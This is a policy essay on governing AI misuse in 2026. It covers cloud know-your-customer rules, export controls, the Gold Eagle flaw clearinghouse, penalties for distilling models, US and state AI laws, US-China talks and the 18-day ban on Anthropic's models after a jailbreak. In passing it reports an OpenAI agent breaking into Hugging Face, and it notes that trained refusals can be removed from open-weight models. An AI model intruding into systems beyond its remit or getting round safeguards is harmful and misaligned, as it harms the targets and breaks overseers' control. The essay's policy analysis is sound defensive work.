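
In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, similar to those that require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. They argued that this would control access more precisely than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and withdraw it at any time, which isn't possible with a chip that is already abroad.

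In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to identify their foreign customers, verify who they were and keep records of their payment details and network addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The executive order behind the reporting duty provisionally set the threshold for such a model at 10^26 calculations. A modern chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, so 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to reach the threshold. A rule like this could reveal a foreign company training a frontier model, but it would not reveal an extortionist renting one server or someone removing the refusals from an existing model.

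Commerce hadn't finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty on his first day in office. The customer checks rested partly on an older order from 2021. In June 2026 CNAS was still recommending that the government penalize foreign routing services without adequate customer checks and issue guidance to make US companies scrutinize suspicious intermediaries more closely. A company building a joint defence should therefore assume that these checks depend on contracts, and check whether Commerce has acted since.

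Export controls don't fill the gap because, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing or access to a model as a controlled item. The department can put a foreign reseller on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, but a US company might still be able to process that reseller's requests legally. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress had not passed when CNAS wrote, would give the department clear authority over this kind of access.

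The export controls that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 show why customer records matter. The government had ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had no choice but to switch the models off for everyone. An email address and a payment card don't reveal a user's nationality, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might need a way to check it.

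### What checks would cost and whom they would miss

The cost of checking customers depends mostly on how many a provider has to check. If a provider has a million business customers and a basic identity check costs $20, checking them all would cost $20 million. A thorough $500 check of only the 5,000 who use the most computing or the most capable models would cost $2.5 million. A large cloud provider could afford either. A small hosting company with a few employees might be unable to do either without shared software, and resellers would soon learn which companies don't check. IAPS suggests that the US standards institute, NIST, develop minimum defences for smaller providers, which often lack the expertise to design their own.

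Identity checks will also miss some shell companies, which exist on paper to hide their owners. But the checks can make a large network of accounts expensive. If each application costs a reseller $50 and all of them succeed, 20,000 accounts cost $1 million. If the checks reject 80% of applications, the reseller must submit 100,000 to get the same number of accounts, at a cost of $5 million. A large AI company might pay that for valuable training data, but few small resellers could afford to.

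No US rule would cover an open-weight model on an attacker's own machine or a Chinese cloud running its own chips. Customer checks work best for closed models, which attackers can't download, and for very large training runs. They shouldn't be judged by whether they stop an extortionist who has a copy of GLM-5.3.

Providers also worry about losing business to competitors that ask fewer questions. Anthropic has partly solved this by applying its 30-day retention rule on every platform that sells its most capable models. AWS can't win customers by offering Fable 5 on laxer retention terms than Google, and the two companies don't need an agreement with each other. A contract between a supplier and each of its sellers also usually carries less antitrust risk than an agreement among the sellers. But the rule covers only Anthropic's most capable models, so a customer who dislikes it can switch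 to another developer's model or to an older Claude.

The reaction to the June terms shows that customers' fear of surveillance is a practical concern. A bank or hospital may have legal duties that rule out sending records to another company, however good that company's intentions. The later arrangement on Bedrock at least keeps the data with a company the customer already trusts. Anthropic adds a useful safeguard to its own reviews by keeping a log, which reviewers can't alter, of every time a reviewer opens a conversation. Cloud providers could do the same and let the customer see the log after an investigation ends.

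A harder objection to answer is that these rules give more power to companies that compete with the firms they monitor. Google can see how much Claude its customers buy and which customers are growing fastest, and it would like to sell them Gemini instead. The June restriction on Fable 5 came after researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude and makes its own models, had used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic argued that other models could have provided the same help. Amazon had good reason to take the result seriously, but a competitor's finding led to a shutdown for every customer.

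A cloud provider can also do more damage with a mistaken ban than a developer can. AWS may suspend a customer from one model or from all of Bedrock, and a start-up that built its product on Bedrock could lose every model it uses at once. Contracts should therefore limit the first suspension to the model concerned unless the danger is urgent, and let the customer appeal to someone who works for neither the cloud provider nor the developer. They should also keep monitoring data away from the provider's sales and model-building teams.

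## Deciding what governments should do

AWS can suspend a customer, but it can't read a foreign army's messages, freeze the assets of someone who copies AI models, make a careless competitor filter biology requests, or negotiate with the Chinese government. Those jobs belong to governments, and the US government worked on all four in 2026, with very uneven results.

### Convening companies and passing on secrets

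President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI told several agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, its government members are the National Cyber Director and the heads of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Their task is to divide up the search for flaws, confirm what the searchers find, and get the most urgent repairs out first.

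Dividing up the search can save a lot of work. Suppose ten companies each use AI to check 1,000 of the 5,000 programs that hospitals depend on, and each picks its programs independently at random. Together they will make 10,000 checks and still miss about 540 programs. With a shared list, they could check all 5,000 with half as many checks.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix vulnerabilities, according to *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026). When it opened, the administration hadn't said who would run it day to day or how it would protect the sensitive data it collects. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that banks reporting their flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism,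 major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws. As with CISA's older indicator service, the number it receives is a poor measure of success. A better measure would be how many days pass between a report and the repair being installed at the hospitals that need it. Gold Eagle also doesn't cover information about attackers. It may get the hospital's login server repaired before the extortionist finds the flaw, but it won't tell Birch whom Alder has banned.

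In October Trump added a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and define the federal government's responsibilities. It adopted its charter on 15 October, so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027.

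The task force may do more good through a reporting system that Michael is to build. Developers would use it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's leaders told companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its first meeting didn't cover any new rules. It can't fine a company that reports late, though the company risks the president's anger and perhaps an investigation by Ferguson's agency under existing consumer law.

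CISA, the agency that usually works with hospitals, utilities and other essential services, has no visible role in the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) think the group could struggle without CISA. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Cybersecurity Dive reports that those who left include many AI security specialists. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source complained that companies now find it harder to know who to share threat intelligence with.

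Leaving CISA out is probably a mistake, even though the weakened agency may be a poor choice to lead. The June order assigns it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and no other agency has comparable contacts among them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead on AI security, partly because it already oversees eight other sectors. A former homeland security official told CyberScoop that trying to name a lead agency would start a bureaucratic turf war. The administration could publish one telephone number and one address for urgent warnings without deciding which agency leads.

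Neither Gold Eagle nor the task force seems designed mainly to tell developers what intelligence agencies know about would-be attackers. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center to do this. US agencies and police forces already use fusion centers, where staff from several organisations combine what they know. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is most worried about biological attacks. Companies already have ways to exchange unclassified warnings about cyberattacks, which are common, but they have no established channel for discussing biological attacks with government. Such attacks are rare, and the most useful information about them is highly classified.

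An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on one step of production. If AI developers knew the step, they could search their accounts for questions about it. But the agency may lose its source if it explains how it knows. It could instead tell a few employees with security clearances at each developer what to search for, without the explanation, and they could run the search and report back.

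Like any secret warning, this could harm innocent users, and the problem would be worse here. If the search flagged a vaccine researcher, she couldn't find out why she had lost her account. The center would need a reviewer who is cleared to see the evidence, doesn't work for the agency that supplied it, and can order a correction. With such a reviewer, the proposal is worth trying, because it would give developers something they can't get by pooling their own records.

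### Acting against foreign attackers

A developer can ban a copier's accounts, but the copier can buy more. IAPS argues that detection without penalties won't deter copying, because the companies accused of copying Claude presumably knew they were breaking the rules. Suppose copying saves a company $40 million and there is a one in five chance that a government will penalise it. The company would do better to stop only if the penalty exceeded $200 million.

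In its April 2026 memorandum on distillation, the White House promised to tell US developers what it knew about who was copying their models and how, and to help the developers coordinate. It also promised to work out good defences with them and to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable for the copying.

The government has made the most progress on the first and third promises. In September, five months after the memorandum, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory describing the copiers' methods and possible defences. The government has made less progress on the second promise, since the antitrust agencies don't appear to have issued the guidance developers wanted. On the fourth, a White House adviser publicly accused Moonshot AI in July, but no sanction or trade listing for distillation seems to have followed by early December.

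IAPS suggests considering two penalties. One is placing a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The department can do this if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company any item covered by US export rules, and the department normally refuses. Another rule would extend the restriction to any firm at least half owned by a listed company, but the department paused that rule until November 2026.

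A listing would hurt a company that still buys American chips, software or equipment. It wouldn't clearly stop the company from querying Claude through a reseller, because the export rules don't treat access to a model as a controlled item. So it would punish past copying more effectively than it would prevent further copying.

The other penalty comes from the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which the government first used in February 2026. The president must identify foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of US trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy, and must then impose at least five of twelve sanctions on them. The Act also covers anyone who gave the thieves significant financial, material or technological support. That might include the resellers' payment services and server companies, which have more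 to lose than an anonymous shop on Taobao.

It is doubtful, though, whether copying Claude's answers counts as stealing a trade secret. Anthropic sells those answers to anyone who pays, so a single answer is hardly secret. IAPS suggests that the abilities extracted from millions of answers might together qualify, but acknowledges that this would be a new interpretation.

The government should start with the cases it can best prove, such as those against resellers who forged identity documents or used stolen keys. Those acts are wrong whether or not distillation is theft, and proving them doesn't require estimating how much Claude contributed to a Chinese model. Before imposing the larger penalties, the agencies could have an independent panel with security clearances check the evidence. Such a check would probably have caught the wrong dates in the September advisory.

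### Setting a floor for everyone

The developer with the weakest safeguards may never join a voluntary agreement, but a government can require every company to meet a minimum standard.

The June executive order doesn't set one. It asks developers to submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of classified testing. CISA, the Treasury and the NSA are responsible for setting up the testing. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of July the White House had shown developers a draft of the standards but hadn't published it.

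Voluntary review has had some effect. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI did more tests. But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", so a less cooperative developer could have released the model immediately.

Congress is considering stricter measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. California and New York already have their own laws, and the European Union has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025.

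| Measure | Whom it covers | What they must test or report | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that agree to take part | Up to 30 days of classified testing before release | Nobody | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | New Commerce regulator | Proposal |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Evaluation and approval before release | New Commerce regulator | Proposal |
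| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Government evaluators work inside the company | New Commerce regulator, and courts through liability | Discussion draft |
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
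| New York | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties normally above 10^25 calculations | Risk tests, protective measures, security and serious incidents, under the extra duties | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

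Laws can treat the same event very differently. Suppose thieves copy the weights of Alder's best model, but nobody has used them yet. California doesn't require Alder to report the theft unless it results in death or injury. The EU's code of practice, which is one way for developers to comply with the law, would require Alder to report the breach within about five days. The same thieves may try Birch's network next, so a regulator should also be able to pass the technical details on to Birch quickly.

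The fines differ just as much. If a safeguard costs a company $50 million a year, the company won't pay for it just to avoid a $1 million fine. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. Bad publicity adds to the penalty in either case, but only if the public finds out.

California also fines large developers that break their own published safety framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, so competitors can rely on it more, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to blocking 95% of dangerous biology requests takes a legal risk that a developer with vaguer wording avoids. Neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for such filters. The EU comes closer by requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks as well as describe them, though it leaves much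 of the method to the company.

Copying can bring a model below a threshold based on computing power without making it less dangerous. If a model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 calculations and copied data saves a quarter of them, the total falls to 0.9 × 10^26, which is below California's threshold. As a sensible precaution, the European Commission can also designate a model below its own threshold based on what the model can do.

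Of the three federal proposals, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would set the strictest minimum, because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous release, but it wouldn't tell companies in advance what safeguards they need. The SAFE AI Act could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability rule seems aimed at cases like the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, and much less at an extortionist who uses a model on purpose. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and it shares its short name with an unrelated Senate bill from July that would bar certain AI models from federal use.

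States are still adding laws. Lau and colleagues report that in July Illinois enacted an AI safety law that Anthropic had endorsed. They also cite a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US stockbrokers. Such a body could hire specialists at industry salaries. Like the nuclear industry's inspectors, it would work best if backed by a government agency that can shut down a company's service.

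### Agreeing with China

A US minimum standard would bind OpenAI and SpaceXAI but not Moonshot AI. An attacker blocked by the US companies can download Moonshot's open-weight models from anywhere. Lau and colleagues mention reports that the administration was weighing a ban on Chinese open-weight models. American start-ups objected that they depend on these models because they are cheaper. A ban would affect those start-ups but would do little to stop an extortionist who already has a copy on his own machine.

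During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, put the next round of talks in November, and the White House gave a similar date (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is unclear whether that round has produced anything. Xinhua's announcement doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for answering a message. A few days after the visit, Trump said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

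The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agent had done it. If the target had been a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials might have spent those five days suspecting a US government attack. Using the channel to explain within hours whose agent it was and how to stop it would help both sides without either losing a commercial advantage.

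Open-weight models are a harder subject because Chinese developers compete by giving them away. Dangerous biology offers the best chance of agreement between the US and China, since an epidemic started with the help of either country's model won't stay in one country. They share less interest in restricting hacking, which both governments do themselves, and hardly any in restricting distillation, which Chinese companies benefit from and American companies want to prevent.

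A rule that open-weight models must refuse biology requests would achieve little, since users can remove trained refusals. The two governments would have to agree to limit what the models are able to do. For example, developers could leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, or hold back the weights of any model that does too well on an agreed test. Anyone can test a published model, so breaches would be easier to detect than secret training. But testers would find a breach only after publication, when nobody can recall the model. To reduce that danger, each government could have its own developers' models tested in its own country before release, using a common test, and the two could exchange brief results.

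Penalties for distillation could make such an agreement harder to reach. If Washington blacklists Moonshot in the same month that it asks Beijing to restrain Moonshot's next release, Beijing has less reason to help. The US government might reasonably accept that, but it should decide whether the penalties or the agreement matters more before it acts. Keeping the incident channel separate from trade disputes would at least protect the channel, which both countries need in an emergency.

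### The 18-day ban and other reasons for distrust

Governments can make all of this worse. Critics of the US government have a strong example in the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline on 12 June. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak behind the decision worked only in narrow cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after talks that included CAISI. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, without agreeing on the facts.

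The ban may have prevented some copying, but it also took the models away from defenders. If vetted software makers were using them to repair 100 flaws a month, 18 days without them would mean about 60 fewer repairs. The ban did not affect attackers who relied on open-weight models. The lasting damage may be to trust, because a developer that has seen a reported jailbreak lead to a shutdown has reason to be less open about the next one.

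A government may sometimes have to act within hours, so speed alone wasn't the fault. The law could allow an emergency order but require the government to give the company its evidence within a day or two, limit the order to the dangerous ability where possible, and exempt vetted defenders. The order could expire after perhaps ten days unless an independent judge or panel renewed it. The government could still impose a justified ban under these conditions.

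Critics also expect rules to arrive too late. In February 2026, the AI information-sharing center that the White House had ordered the year before was still in "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models keep trailing closed models by four to seven months, they will match today's best closed models about a year before those measures start. A law should therefore set the duty, such as making models resist dangerous biology requests, and let a regulator update the test for meeting it.

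The government is also short of experts. CAISI's director left in July after three months in the job. If reviewing a model takes six specialists one month, a regulator with 30 can review five models at a time, and the sixth developer has to wait. Under the MONITOR Act's approval rule, this queue would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Congress shouldn't require approvals before it pays for the staff, but it could require incident reports almost immediately, because a small office can receive and forward them.

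Leaks are another risk, because a government that collects every company's flaws becomes a target itself. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that financial regulators had to defend their security practices before Congress on 1 December after a breach of a Treasury system. Treasury also leads the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. No public evidence connects the two, but companies will reasonably ask how the clearinghouse stores their reports. It could keep only a description of each flaw and leave the working attack code with the company that found it.

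Rules may also protect large companies from new competitors, which is Ferguson's argument against combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. California's revenue threshold partly addresses this by sparing smaller developers the heaviest duties. But it leaves a gap, because attackers may target a developer regardless of its revenue. A better rule would base duties on what a model can do, and the government or larger developers would supply free filters to small companies that need them.

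### Whom voluntary schemes leave out

Supporters of binding rules can accept most of these criticisms and still point to gaps in the White House's September accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed it, but NPR's list of signatories doesn't include Amazon or Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud providers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which gives nobody a way to enforce it. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

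A company that expects to gain from weak safeguards is the least likely to adopt strong ones voluntarily. This matters less in the EU, where the law applies even to companies that don't sign the code of practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and still has to show in some other way that it meets the requirements. American law gives careful developers no comparable assurance that their competitors will have to meet similar requirements.

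The reply is weaker for companies that regulators struggle to reach. The EU's rules formally apply to a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no money there, and the weights will stay online. Anonymous resellers would ignore a reporting duty. A legal minimum does the most good among companies with offices, customers and assets to lose, such as SpaceXAI, Meta, the cloud providers and new US developers.

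Congress could begin by giving those companies two duties that need few officials and can't easily wait for voluntary agreement. The first is to report stolen model weights within days, even if no one has yet been harmed. The second is to keep a working filter that blocks help with biological weapons on any service whose model is capable enough to give that help. An outside body would test the filter without warning. This second duty would mostly burden the companies that have been leaving the work to others.
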